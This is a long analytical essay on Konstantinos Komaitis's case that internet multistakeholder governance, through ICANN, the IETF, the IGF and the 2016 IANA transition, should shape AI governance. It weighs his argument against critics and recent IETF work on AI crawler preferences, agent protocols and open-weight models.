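# Konstantinos Komaitis on what internet governance can teach AI governance

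## Komaitis and the bodies that run the internet

Konstantinos Komaitis is an internet policy specialist who argues that governments, companies, engineers and civil society should govern artificial intelligence together, much as they have governed the internet. He first made the case at length in *Why Internet Governance Must Inform AI Governance* (2023), which draws three lessons about who should take part and argues that neither states nor businesses can govern AI alone. The newest version of his argument, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (2026), adds that the knowledge needed to govern AI should be spread across many connected institutions, because no single centre can govern a system that complex.

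Komaitis has worked in the system they recommend. They taught internet policy for seven years at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow, then became a senior director at the Internet Society, the non-profit that is the legal home of the internet's main standards body. There they worked on the IANA transition, the 2016 handover from the US government described below, which they cite as a success. Komaitis now leads work on digital governance at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, and sits on the board of the Global Network Initiative, where technology companies and human rights groups work together on free expression and privacy, according to *Konstantinos Komaitis*, a staff profile from the council's research lab, DFRLab.

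### Who decides, and who is only heard

In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, engineers and civil society all take part in making the rules, whereas in multilateral governance only states decide, though others may speak. Most disputes over running the internet, and now many over AI, are about which of the two an institution practises.

Both sides appeal to the *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), which governments adopted that November to close the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN process with meetings in Geneva and Tunis. Under the standard definition, in paragraph 34, internet governance is what governments, the private sector and civil society do when, "in their respective roles", they develop and apply the shared principles, rules, procedures and programmes that shape the network.

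That last phrase matters because the governments spelled out the roles in the next paragraph, and the roles are unequal. Authority over internet-related public policy "is the sovereign right of States". The private sector has an important role in technical and economic development, and civil society has one "especially at community level". Elsewhere in the agenda, the governments agreed that international management of the internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", and that governments should make public policy in consultation with everyone else. They also kept themselves out of day-to-day technical operations and praised the private sector's lead there. Diplomats who want states in charge can therefore cite the agenda as easily as Komaitis can.

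The wording came from a compromise. A UN working group drafted the definition before the Tunis meeting, and one of its members, Wolfgang Kleinwächter, credited the group with bridging an American view that the private sector should lead and a Chinese-backed view that governments should. CircleID's *Multistakeholderism and Its Discontents* reports his view and that of another internet governance scholar, Bill Drake, who thought the definition made internet governance inseparable from the multistakeholder model. Komaitis reads it as Drake does. In *The UN Wants More Say Over the Future of the Internet* (2023) they quote paragraph 34 as the founding statement of the model, but do not quote the paragraph on state authority that follows it.

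The Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024) points out that the people who set up the internet's technical institutions in the 1990s never used the word "multistakeholder". They wanted private non-profits that were open to the public and organised around the internet instead of nation-states. In a submission to the UN, *Global Digital Compact* (2023), Komaitis writes that engineers, agencies and businesses built a decentralised network by collaborating, and that the governments at Geneva and Tunis then recognised that its future depended on more collaboration. The two accounts agree that the practice is older than the label, but they differ on whether it was meant to keep states at a distance or to include everybody.

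### ICANN: private rules, enforced by contract

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a Californian non-profit that coordinates the internet's identifiers. It is best known for managing the root zone, the master list of domain endings such as .org and .fr, where computers start when they look up a name. It also allocates blocks of numerical addresses to regional registries, which distribute them further.

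ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) set out who makes policy. The private sector leads a bottom-up process, though "private sector" here covers civil society, engineers, academics and ordinary users as well as business. Separate groups develop policy on generic names, country-code names and addresses. If a policy would substantially affect the internet's operation or outside parties, the board must publish the proposal at least 21 days before voting on it, let people comment and reply to one another's comments, and ask governments for their opinion where public policy is at stake. After the vote, the board must publish its reasons and how each director voted.

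ICANN's remit is deliberately narrow. It can sign and enforce contracts, but it holds no regulatory power from any government and may not regulate the services that use domain names or the content they carry. Registries, the companies that run domain endings, and registrars, the companies that sell names under those endings to the public, sign agreements that require them to follow ICANN's policies. They comply because they have promised to, and because their business depends on a place in a system that nearly every computer in the world uses.

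Governments take part in ICANN through the Governmental Advisory Committee, which had 184 member governments and 41 intergovernmental organisations as observers by March 2026, according to ICANN's *Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC)* (2026), a briefing for newcomers. The committee advises the board but does not instruct it, which is close to the reverse of a multilateral body, where states decide and everyone else advises. The board must explain any departure from the committee's advice. If the advice has the committee's full consensus, the board can reject it only with a vote of at least 60 per cent, and the two sides must then look for a solution both can accept. Full consensus means that no member formally objects, so a single government can remove this protection by objecting.

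### The IETF: standards nobody has to adopt

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the technical standards that let separately built networks and devices work together. It has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, comment on a draft or submit one. People take part as individuals, not as delegates of a company or a country. But the work takes time and expertise, which favours engineers whose employers pay for both.

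Working groups settle technical questions by "rough consensus" rather than by vote. This means that the participants have properly considered the objections, even if they have not satisfied every objector. A chair judges whether the group has reached that point. A lone critic with a sound technical objection can therefore hold up a popular proposal, but only until the group has answered it. A steering group of senior engineers reviews the result before publication, and participants who think a chair misjudged the consensus can appeal.

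Publication obliges nobody to do anything. Manufacturers and network operators adopt a standard because equipment that follows it can communicate with everyone else's, and equipment that ignores it may not. Komaitis counts this voluntary participation, together with open standards, among the design choices that kept the internet open. The incentive is strong when a device would be useless without the standard and much weaker when the old way still works. Engineers designed IPv6, the successor to the internet's original addressing scheme, in the 1990s, and operators are still moving to it. (Governments and large customers can also make a standard compulsory by law or by contract, but that force comes from them and not from the IETF.)

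The same procedure now applies to some AI questions. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (2026), Komaitis and Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI accountability, point to proposals at the IETF for identifying AI agents, the programs that act online on someone's behalf, and for checking who authorised them to do what. Such a proposal has to pass a working group and a review before it becomes a standard, and software makers then have to choose to build it.

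### The IGF: a forum without decisions

The Tunis summit created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF). The governments asked the UN Secretary-General to convene it by mid-2006 and invite all stakeholders. Its mandate is to discuss public policy, exchange information, advise on bringing internet access to developing countries, identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". The governments described the forum as both multilateral and multi-stakeholder, which reflects the wider compromise at Tunis.

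The Internet Governance Forum has no oversight function, replaces no existing institution and stays out of technical operations. Its meetings end without decisions, so there is nothing to comply with. Any influence it has comes later, when people who met there return to ministries, companies or standards bodies that do make decisions.

Critics regard this as a serious defect. Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* says the forum is "widely seen as a mere talking shop" and warns that powerful governments and companies will take their real decisions elsewhere if a multistakeholder body cannot enforce anything. Komaitis has conceded much of this, writing in March 2023 that the IGF had suffered from "fatigue, complacency and a lack of vision" and that the multistakeholder model had not produced transformative results. Komaitis values the model because it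 lets people take part without a government's permission and exposes what governments and companies are doing. Those benefits are real, particularly for activists from countries that silence them at home, but they are smaller than the claims usually made for the model, including some of Komaitis's own.

### How the US government gave up the IANA functions

The 2016 handover is the best evidence that a multistakeholder process can produce more than discussion. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) is the name for a set of record-keeping jobs: maintaining the root zone, allocating addresses at the top level, and keeping registers of the codes that internet protocols use. The work is clerical, but an error or a politically motivated change in the root zone could cut off a whole domain ending. ICANN did this work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which gave one government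 a special position over a global resource.

In March 2014 the department's telecommunications agency announced that it would let the contract expire if the internet community produced an acceptable plan. According to ICANN, the plan had to support the multistakeholder model, keep the domain name system secure and stable, meet the needs of those who use the IANA services, and keep the internet open. The agency also ruled out any plan that would replace it with another government or an intergovernmental body.

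People who deal with domain names drafted one part of the plan, the regional address registries and their members drafted another, and the IETF drafted the part on protocol codes. A coordination group drawn from across the internet's organisations then combined the parts. The IETF and the registries had a fairly easy time because they already had their own agreements with ICANN. The domain name part was harder because it had to settle who could discipline ICANN's board once the American contract lapsed.

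A second working group answered that question with the Empowered Community, through which ICANN's constituent groups can act jointly against the board. They can reject a budget or a strategic plan, dismiss one director or all of them, start a binding review, and withhold approval from changes to the most important bylaws. Governments belong to it through their advisory committee, which led to some hard bargaining. The 60 per cent rule for rejecting government advice comes from this package, and the working group's recommendation is in ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016), dated that February. In exchange, the governments get no vote when other groups want to challenge a board decision that followed the governments' consensus advice.

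ICANN's constituent groups reviewed the two proposals, and the board sent them to the US government in March 2016. The telecommunications agency concluded in June that they met its conditions. Four US states sued to stop the handover but failed to get an emergency order, and the contract expired on 1 October. Oversight of ICANN passed from the US government to the Empowered Community. The same staff continued to maintain the records, now in an ICANN affiliate.

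Komaitis fairly calls the transition one of the model's key milestones. Engineers, companies, activists and officials from many countries negotiated a detailed constitutional settlement in about two years, and it has held for a decade. The groups involved still use the procedures it set up. According to the Number Resource Organization, which represents the regional address registries, ICANN's board approved changes in May 2026 to how the community reviews the naming work. Such amendments also need the Empowered Community's consent. But in this case one government held the power in question and was willing to give it up. That government wrote the conditions and judged whether the plan met them. The task was narrow, and the organisation doing it was already doing it well. The transition is good evidence that such a process can design an institution once a state has agreed to give up control,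 but much weaker evidence that it can make a state or a company do so.

### What the UN decided in 2025

The IGF never had that kind of security. Its mandate was temporary and came up for renewal, most recently at WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the Tunis summit. In July 2025 Komaitis addressed the diplomats preparing the review. In his statement, *The multistakeholder model is the engine that powers the internet*, he said that paragraph 34 of the Tunis Agenda "must stand" and that governments should make the IGF permanent, fund it, and support its regional and national versions. He also said that "enhanced cooperation", a Tunis phrase that governments seeking a larger role like to invoke, should cover work in many places, including ICANN's governmental committee, and not only in "UN corridors".

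Komaitis got most of this. On 17 December 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025) made the IGF a permanent UN forum, with a continuing secretariat in the Department of Economic and Social Affairs. The member states reaffirmed the paragraph 34 definition, including the phrase "respective roles", and agreed that internet governance must remain global and multistakeholder. They welcomed the more than 170 national, regional and youth forums that have formed around the IGF. They also called on the IGF to establish a dialogue among governments, with all stakeholders taking part. This dialogue could draw in ministries that have stayed away, or it could come to matter more than the rest of the meeting.

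The states nearly failed to agree. Late drafts drew objections to dozens of paragraphs, and the president of the General Assembly had to step in, according to Afnic, the registry for France's .fr domain. The states then adopted the text without a vote. They reaffirmed the Tunis provisions on enhanced cooperation and referred to an earlier working group on the subject, which left both Komaitis's reading and the rival one possible.

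The resolution's weak point was funding. It promises the IGF "appropriate staffing and resources" under the UN's ordinary budget procedures but doesn't specify an amount. The member states invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding for the forum before the end of the Assembly's session in September 2026. Permanent status lets the forum plan further ahead, but its powers are the same as in 2005 and don't include making decisions.

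## What Komaitis says AI governance can take from the internet

By November 2023, governments were starting AI initiatives faster than anyone could coordinate them. The UN had just announced an advisory panel, the G7 had agreed on a set of principles, and Britain was about to host a summit. Komaitis expected these efforts to overlap and conflict, and he offered the people running them three lessons from the internet.

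### The three lessons

Komaitis wants everyone with a stake in AI to have somewhere to share what they know. Komaitis writes that this kind of collaboration produced workable solutions to complex issues on the internet, "at least most of the time". Komaitis expects AI to be at least as complex, and likes the multistakeholder approach because it is flexible and lets participants make mistakes and fix them.

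They also want the Global South involved from the beginning, though the example they use was partly a failure. The governments at WSIS tied communications technology to development goals, which gave poorer countries a way to participate. The internet then developed faster than many of those countries could follow, and a digital divide opened that the internet community has spent years trying to close. Geoff Huston, chief scientist of the Asia-Pacific address registry, however, writes in *Internet Governance* (2025) that the divide was already widening before the summit, which governments held partly because of it, and that it is now as big as ever. On either account, poorer countries took part in WSIS and still did not get equal access. An early invitation to AI talks may not help them much either, unless it comes with money and infrastructure.

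The third lesson is to give civil society a voice. Komaitis credits campaign groups with reminding states of their human rights obligations and companies of their users' freedoms, and with balancing companies' commercial interests against states' political ambitions. Komaitis thinks AI needs the same pressure because people can use it for warfare and misinformation. This is plausible, but Komaitis doesn't name a decision that these groups changed. The IANA handover would have been a good example, since activists helped negotiate the rules that now bind ICANN's board.

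### From shared knowledge to shared decisions

One argument lies behind all three lessons:

1. AI raises too many questions, and too complicated ones, for any single actor to answer, whether a state or a business.
2. Multistakeholder processes pool what different actors know and let them correct errors as they learn.
3. So multistakeholder processes should govern AI.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Suppose a welfare office uses an AI model to flag suspicious claims. The developer knows how it built the model, the office knows what its staff do with the flags, and a claimant who loses a month's money to a wrong flag knows the harm it does, but none of them knows all three. The second premise depends on how well such processes have worked in practice, and the evidence on that is mixed.

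Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If knowledge is dispersed, rule-makers should hear from everyone, but they could still decide alone. Karl Auerbach, a former ICANN director, makes this point in a comment on CircleID's *The Internet's Two Bodies*. As a member of the California Bar, Auerbach can comment early on candidates for judgeships but has no part in choosing the judges. Auerbach thinks stakeholders should inform decisions but not make them, because organised groups with narrow interests would end up outweighing ordinary people.

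Komaitis therefore needs another premise. They could argue that people who decide alone tend to ignore inconvenient information, so the welfare office would listen to claimants and change nothing. Or they could argue that people have a right to help make the rules that affect them, however well informed the rule-maker is. That claim is about fairness, so facts about who knows what can't settle it. Komaitis distinguishes consultation from collaboration elsewhere, but the 2023 argument rests mainly on who has relevant knowledge.

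The internet's engineers also had a practical reason to share decisions. IETF standards are voluntary, so the engineers needed the agreement of the people who would implement them. A parliament can fine companies that ignore its laws, so it does not need their consent, though it will probably write better laws if it listens to them.

### Is AI a commons?

Komaitis found a better premise in the work of Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate who studied how communities manage fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. As Komaitis (2026) summarises her research in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, she found that durable and fair arrangements rarely come from a central authority. They depend on the people affected helping to make, monitor and revise the rules. Those people help decide as well as being heard, so Ostrom's work would fill the gap in the 2023 argument if AI were the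 kind of resource she studied.

Komaitis says that AI "increasingly resembles" a common-pool resource, because many people's data went into it, it has large social effects, and companies or bureaucracies could restrict access to it. Economists usually define the term more narrowly, as a resource that is hard to keep people out of and that each user depletes. Fish stocks fit this definition, but a commercial AI model mostly doesn't, because the company can close anyone's account and one person's questions don't use the model up, although they do take computing capacity. Fishers on the same stretch of coast can also watch one another, and they all suffer if the stock collapses, whereas the people AI affects live all over the world and may have little in common.

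Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford and a trustee of the Internet Society, raises a related difficulty in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* People had a strong reason to share one system for domain names, because each name has to lead to the same place for everybody. But Mok doubts that anyone sane wants "one world, one AI". Most governments would like more competition, and many want their own AI to protect their autonomy and languages.

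The comparison with a fishery works better for the web pages that AI developers collect to train their models. Publishers struggle to block the programs that collect their pages, and if AI answers draw readers away, publishers have less reason to put anything new online. Ostrom's findings offer fairly strong support for the claim that publishers and readers should help write the rules on collecting, but much weaker support for the idea that everyone affected by AI should share in all decisions about it.

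### Four design aims and the bodies to pursue them

In the same essay Komaitis takes four aims for AI from the design of the early internet:

- **Interoperability.** Users should be able to move between AI systems and combine models, so that no provider can lock them in.
- **Transparency about objectives.** People should be able to see the assumptions, goals and constraints that shape a model, as well as its outputs.
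- **User control.** Users should be able to modify and audit the systems that affect their lives.
- **Public and cooperative alternatives.** These should exist alongside corporate systems, with public funding and policy behind them. Komaitis mentions open-source language models from universities and non-profits, worker-owned AI platforms, and local projects in which communities govern the use of their own data.

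They also propose participatory impact assessments for any use of AI that affects fundamental rights, and formal accountability bodies that let users and workers question and contest automated decisions. In the welfare example, claimants and caseworkers would help assess the flagging system, and a claimant who lost money to a wrong flag could challenge the decision. Komaitis wants transparency rules to focus on governance choices, and regards full disclosure of code as an illusory demand.

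Komaitis only outlines these proposals. He doesn't specify who would run an assessment, whether its findings could stop a system from going live, or whether the accountability body could overturn a decision. Sophia Bekele's account of ICANN suggests that the power to overturn decisions matters a great deal. In CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, she reviews cases from ICANN's Independent Review Process, in which a panel decides whether the board has broken ICANN's bylaws. One company won its case and about $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still turned down its applications for .inc, .llc and .llp. The domain seller Namecheap won on transparency, but the contracts it had complained about did not change. Bekele concludes that the system gives no meaningful remedy even to those who win.

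Bekele is not neutral, because their company, DotConnectAfrica, fought ICANN for years over the right to run .africa and did not get it. By Bekele's account, the company won its review, but a court then refused on procedural grounds to hear the rest of its evidence. Bekele was answering Mok, not Komaitis, and Mok replied that Bekele had misread the article, which rejected ICANN as a model for AI. But Mok accepted that the examples were "no doubt true". Because one litigant selected them, they can't show how often ICANN's remedies fail. They do show that someone can have standing before an accountability body, win, and still get nothing, so the bodies Komaitis proposes would need the power to change a decision.

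The .africa dispute also complicates the lesson about the Global South. Bekele says ICANN advised the African Union to oppose the application from Bekele's company through the governments' advisory committee. If so, African governments used their influence in ICANN against an African company, and "including the Global South" doesn't settle whether the governments or the company should prevail.

Much of Komaitis's programme depends on states, which would have to mandate interoperability, enforce rules on access to data, and fund non-profit research. The internet's engineers achieved interoperability by agreement through the IETF, without mandates. But an AI company can sell a useful product that doesn't work with anyone else's, so Komaitis has to ask legislatures to require interoperability.

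### The IETF's work on AI as a test

The IETF is now writing AI standards. In January 2025 it set up a working group on AI Preferences so that websites can tell AI developers how their content may be used. Many websites already use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to skip some or all pages. The group set out to define a shared vocabulary of preferences, ways to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling preferences that conflict.

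The IETF working group expected to finish by September 2025. When the chairs asked for final comments that month, several participants objected to the whole approach. They said that AI is a technique, so refusing "AI" was like refusing a programming language. Search engines use AI at many stages, so it was hard for a publisher to refuse AI and still appear in search results. The editors then proposed a vocabulary based on purposes, such as training a model or showing search results, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025).

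This is good evidence for Komaitis's second premise. People outside the drafting found a basic mistake before it became a standard, and the group changed course. But the process was slow, and the group's deadlines moved back a year, to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, told an IETF meeting in March 2026 that the group made progress when it met but little in between. Meanwhile, others produced their own versions. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* describes one from Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for websites, and another from a collective backed mainly by American publishers.

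Then, on 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a different proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It uses the existing robots.txt format, so a site could refuse AI training by every participating company by adding a few lines. Kevin Kelley, who works for Anthropic, submitted it as an individual draft, which has no official standing at the IETF. Cooper (2026) warns in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the signal could still become the standard in practice if the four largest search and AI providers support it and websites adopt it.

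Kelley's draft relies on the working group's definition of AI training but leaves out search, even though two of the companies supporting the draft run almost the entire web search market. Cooper thinks the companies could have made it simple for a site to allow search and refuse training. After heated discussion, the working group had provisionally settled most of a definition of search, and it was still arguing about other uses of content by finished models. Publishers could join that discussion and improve the group's text, but the companies chose which part of it to put into use.

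The standard also gives publishers no way to check whether a company has kept its word. The IETF excluded enforcement and the auditing of AI training from the group's charter. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, explains that a separate IETF group is working on ways for crawlers to prove who they are. A crawler that does so can still ignore a publisher's wishes. In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI presents its support as voluntary.

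Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features without losing their place in ordinary results, according to Howell (2026) in *Google Opt-Outs*. The order is legally binding and covers much of what Kelley's draft leaves out.

These rules also affect readers. Digital Medusa, in *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy*, argues that a publisher who opts out under a broad definition may also block the summaries, translations and assistants that people use to access knowledge. In July 2026, the IETF reported that 53 per cent of its participants came from industry, 22 per cent from academia, 9 per cent from civil society and 8 per cent from government. Participation is open, but most readers have never heard of the IETF, which leaves the process some way short of Komaitis's first lesson.

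A proposal on AI agents has run into a similar problem. At a meeting in Vienna in July 2026, participants considered a new group to standardise how agents communicate. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) record a non-binding show of hands. Participants thought the need for interoperability was clear by 155 to 30 and favoured forming a group by 154 to 51, but they rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. Asked whether they would implement the protocols, 42 said yes, 28 said no and 40 had no opinion. One participant wondered why developers would rebuild on an IETF protocol when existing ones already did much of what they needed.

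The method seems to apply where separate systems connect, provided that the companies on both sides want a connection. It does not cover the objectives a company gives its model or how a welfare office uses that model. The draft charter for the agents group put agents' "behavioral security" out of scope, and one participant objected. Of Komaitis's four aims, the IETF can help most with interoperability.

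### What the multistakeholder model has achieved

Only seven months before the three lessons, Komaitis conceded in an essay that the model had not produced transformative results, and he called the term "empty of substance" from overuse. His later claim that collaboration usually turned complex issues into solutions is hard to reconcile with that concession, unless the solutions were useful but small.

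Komaitis still saw two benefits in the model, participation without a government's permission and transparency about what governments and companies do. Both would be worth having even if the process never settled anything. They are harder to get in AI, where people often need a company's permission instead. An activist can join an IETF mailing list today, but can't find out how a company trained its AI model unless the company agrees to say or a law requires it to.

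Huston's view of the record is harsher. The IGF grew out of a dispute over the American government's special position, and in Huston's account it never resolved that dispute. Revelations about American surveillance then weakened the government's resolve to keep control. If Huston is right, the handover that Komaitis counts as a success for the model resulted in good part from events outside the model. Huston does credit the IGF with helping people understand how the internet had split into many separate markets, with no national telephone company in charge of the whole service.

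In April 2025 Huston also predicted that national pressures would end multistakeholder governance. So far that has not happened, and in December 2025 the UN made the IGF permanent. Huston's more damaging criticism is that the attempt to make private firms protect the public interest has failed, and that it is naive to expect restraint from them without regulation and penalties. Large technology companies became dominant while the internet's multistakeholder bodies were in place. Even though those bodies had no mandate to stop this, it counts against relying on similar ones to restrain AI companies.

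Milton Mueller, the scholar who wrote *The Power to Govern Ourselves*, says the word "multistakeholder" was absent from the founding of ICANN. His larger complaint is that the label doesn't specify who decides or how, and anybody can claim it by inviting a lot of people to a meeting. Alexander Klimburg, a senior fellow at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, replied in CircleID that the American government papers behind ICANN referred repeatedly to "stakeholders", and that UN conferences were using "multistakeholder" by the early 1990s. He also argues that open deliberation can make a decision legitimate even if participants have no vote.

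Klimburg has shown that the idea is older than Mueller acknowledges, but that doesn't settle who decides when deliberation ends in disagreement. Komaitis's argument from knowledge doesn't settle this either. ICANN and the IETF both have procedures for such cases, but Komaitis has not yet proposed one for AI.

Mueller doubts that anyone could build an ICANN for AI. ICANN took more than a decade to become stable, and in 2002 its own president called the experiment a failure and asked governments to rescue it. It survived partly because everybody needed one consistent set of names. In a piece published by the Internet Governance Project, Mueller asks of those who want global AI governance, "What is their point of leverage?" AI has no root zone, and Mueller thinks interests differ too much, especially in national security, for a common institution. Mueller instead expects overlapping networks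 that rely mostly on reputation and cooperation and sometimes on state power. Komaitis's 2026 proposal for a network of connected institutions is similar. Mok also rejects ICANN as a template but, like Komaitis, wants AI governance to copy its inclusion of civil society. Mok writes that civil society was part of ICANN from the start and that AI governance has nothing comparable.

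## Where Komaitis says AI differs from the internet

Komaitis wants AI governance to borrow from the internet, yet thinks the two technologies distribute power in opposite ways. Komaitis also thinks that people agreed on what internet governance was for but don't agree on what AI governance is for, and that many countries lack the equipment and experience to take part.

### Open protocols and closed models

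In the April 2026 essay that proposes the four design aims, Komaitis argues that a technology's architecture shapes its politics. The early internet kept intelligence at its edges. The network carried data, and the people and computers at either end decided what to do with it. Nobody owned the core protocols, TCP/IP for moving data and HTTP for web pages, so even a dominant company had to follow rules it did not control. Leading AI systems keep intelligence at the centre, with the few companies that hold the data, expertise and computing power.

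Komaitis sums up the differences in a series of contrasts, illustrated here with everyday examples. The internet was permissionless, while AI is "credentialed". Anyone could put up a website without asking, but a programmer who builds on a leading AI model usually needs an account, which the company can close. The internet was also interoperable, while AI is enclosed. Email passes between rival providers, but a business that has built its software around one AI model may have to rewrite and retest it to use another. The internet let users leave, while AI makes them more dependent. A blogger could move to another host, but a claimant can't leave the welfare office's flagging system. Finally, the internet's designers expected users to surprise them, while AI companies build systems to predict what users will do. Komaitis cites TikTok's feed, which picks videos so that users don't have to, and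 fears that people who seldom choose will get worse at choosing.

These contrasts seem strong partly because Komaitis makes an uneven comparison between the internet's protocols and AI companies' products. A social network also requires an account and is hard to leave. Komaitis accepts that such "walled gardens" grew on top of the open protocols.

In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) compare internet protocols with AI protocols. Their main case is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024 to give AI agents a single format for using outside tools. Anyone can build on it, and OpenAI, Google and Amazon support it, so it is neither enclosed nor credentialed. But two lead maintainers hold final authority over it for life. The foundation that has housed it since December 2025 gives a board seat to each of its eight top-tier members, the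 most its charter allows, and all eight are companies. At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of ten randomly chosen participants appoints the leaders, and participants can petition to have a leader removed. Bucknall and colleagues don't allege that anyone has abused their power over MCP. Their findings suggest that AI companies will open up connections between their systems more readily than they will share control of the rules, which makes ownership the strongest part of Komaitis's contrast between AI and the internet.

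Vint Cerf, who co-designed TCP/IP and now works with a company that has invested heavily in AI, sees less centralisation in AI than Komaitis does. He said at a 2025 IGF session, recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025), that everyone who prompts a language model adapts it to their own needs. Prompting does adapt the answers people get, but the company that provides the model still decides which one they are prompting and can replace it overnight.

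### Open models as a counterexample

Komaitis acknowledges that people can inspect, modify and run some AI tools on their own machines, but calls such tools "exceptions rather than the norm". By contrast, Mark Datysgeld says in a February 2026 comment on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* that much of the progress in language models comes from academic and open research, with major contributions from China. Datysgeld adds that models with downloadable weights are quickly catching up with earlier closed ones. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. According to Datysgeld, the bots plaguing the internet in 2026 run on local copies of the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, not on ChatGPT or Claude. The comment suggests that open models are in real use, but it gives no usage figures to show that they have become the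 norm.

A company that has downloaded a model can run it without an account, adjust it, and keep using it after the developer stops supporting it. This answers much of what Komaitis says about permission and exit. Datysgeld adds that anyone can copy a model's weights, retrain them and work around a policy they dislike, and that open models can already do a wide range of tasks on a consumer graphics card with 12 to 16 gigabytes of memory.

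The strongest open models need far more than that. Datysgeld's example of one that competes with closed models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, has 397 billion parameters, which take up about 200 gigabytes even when heavily compressed to half a byte each.

Training is a bigger obstacle still. To make a leading model, a developer runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. People who download the weights get the result of that computing but not the chips. They can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on their own examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, people could keep using the ones they had, but very few could train a successor. Open weights spread the use of AI and some control over it, but whoever can pay for the training still decides what to build next. Komaitis underrates open models as a way out for users,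 but is right about who holds most of the power.

### Can people redirect AI if its chances are "effectively zero"?

Komaitis puts the probability that AI will, on balance, enable democracy at "effectively zero". He argues that monopolies captured even the open, decentralised internet, so a centralised technology that predicts and shapes behaviour has virtually no chance of resisting them. Yet he ends the essay by asking people to redirect AI, and says that choices about ownership and governance will shape its future.

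One way to reconcile the two is to read the forecast as applying only to AI as companies now build it. Komaitis comes close to this when he warns of what will happen "without such intervention", though the forecast itself states no condition. The two are also consistent if redirecting AI would only limit the damage, but then the four design aims would achieve much less than the essay suggests.

The conditional reading is more sensible, but even then little supports the number. If openness did not save the internet from monopolies, architecture alone doesn't determine who gains power. Laws and markets matter too, and legislatures can change both, whether a technology is open or closed. Komaitis's best reply is that the open internet still left dissidents somewhere to publish after the monopolies arrived. That is a good reason to want open AI systems, but it doesn't justify putting the odds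 near zero.

### One aim for the internet, many for AI

By July 2026 Komaitis had shifted focus from architecture to purpose. In *The Internet Had a North Star* (2026), written after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Komaitis argues that the internet's architects shared a single aim, to let networks connect regardless of place, owner or political borders. Governments fought, and still fight, over privacy, censorship and surveillance, but standards and institutions developed around that aim. Komaitis sees no such shared aim for AI, which might be a source of growth, a scientific tool, a weapon or a commercial platform. Governments have not agreed on whether to speed it up, restrain it or share it out.

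The internet's history was less harmonious than this suggests. People agreed that networks should connect, but they fought for years over how. In the 1980s the European Community, national telephone administrations and large manufacturers such as IBM backed OSI, a rival to the TCP/IP protocols that official standards bodies were still negotiating. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, TCP/IP won because researchers and universities were already using it, and by the early 1990s many of the OSI committees were organising their own work by email that ran on TCP/IP.

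Connecting networks is also a far narrower aim than deciding what AI is for. Governments never agreed on what the internet was for in that broad sense, as their disputes over censorship show, but they could put the question aside because they wanted the connections anyway.

At the 2025 IGF session, Bill Drake described this as a matter of need. Radio stations had to avoid interfering with one another and telephone networks had to interconnect, so states cooperated even when they disagreed about how. Drake could not see which parts of AI absolutely require such cooperation, and warned against assuming that a new technology creates a demand for international rules. If he is right, governments and companies can mostly get what they want from AI without one another's agreement, and this lack of need is a more basic obstacle to AI governance than the lack of a common vision.

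### Who loses by ignoring a standard

Drake's point implies a difference in incentives that Komaitis does not spell out. Suppose a broadband provider replaces the internet's common protocols with a private system. Its customers can't open websites or receive email, and they complain within minutes. The provider goes back to the common protocols without a regulator having to step in.

Suppose an AI developer drops a safety standard that requires it to test, before release, whether a model will help people attack computer networks. The model still writes letters and code as well as before, so customers notice nothing, and the developer releases it a month earlier than a more careful rival. If someone later uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital suffers most of the harm.

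Cihon (2019) made a similar distinction in *Standards for AI Governance*. Market incentives will lead companies to help develop standards for AI products, but are too weak to make them adopt standards for fundamental research and other work far from a sale. A hospital buying a diagnostic system can insist on a certificate, but has no similar influence over experiments in the developer's laboratory.

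Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are more optimistic about voluntary standards. (This Mueller is Alexander Mueller, a legal researcher, not Milton Mueller.) They argue that competition between standards helps companies learn which practices work, and that private bodies can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. They concede that nobody has to comply and that industry may capture the process, but defend standards as a second-best option that works better in practice than traditional regulation. Their argument is strongest where customers can see what they are paying for, and much weaker for the people in the hospital example, who bought nothing from the AI developer.

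The internet has had the same trouble getting its own safety measures adopted. Engineers standardised HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still didn't use it by default. Sites loaded without it, and certificates were expensive and awkward to install. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this changed after the service Let's Encrypt made certificates cheap and simple, browsers began warning users about unencrypted sites, and the US government made federal sites support HTTPS. DNSSEC, which protects the domain name system against forged answers, dates from 2005, and its adoption rate is still below 10%.

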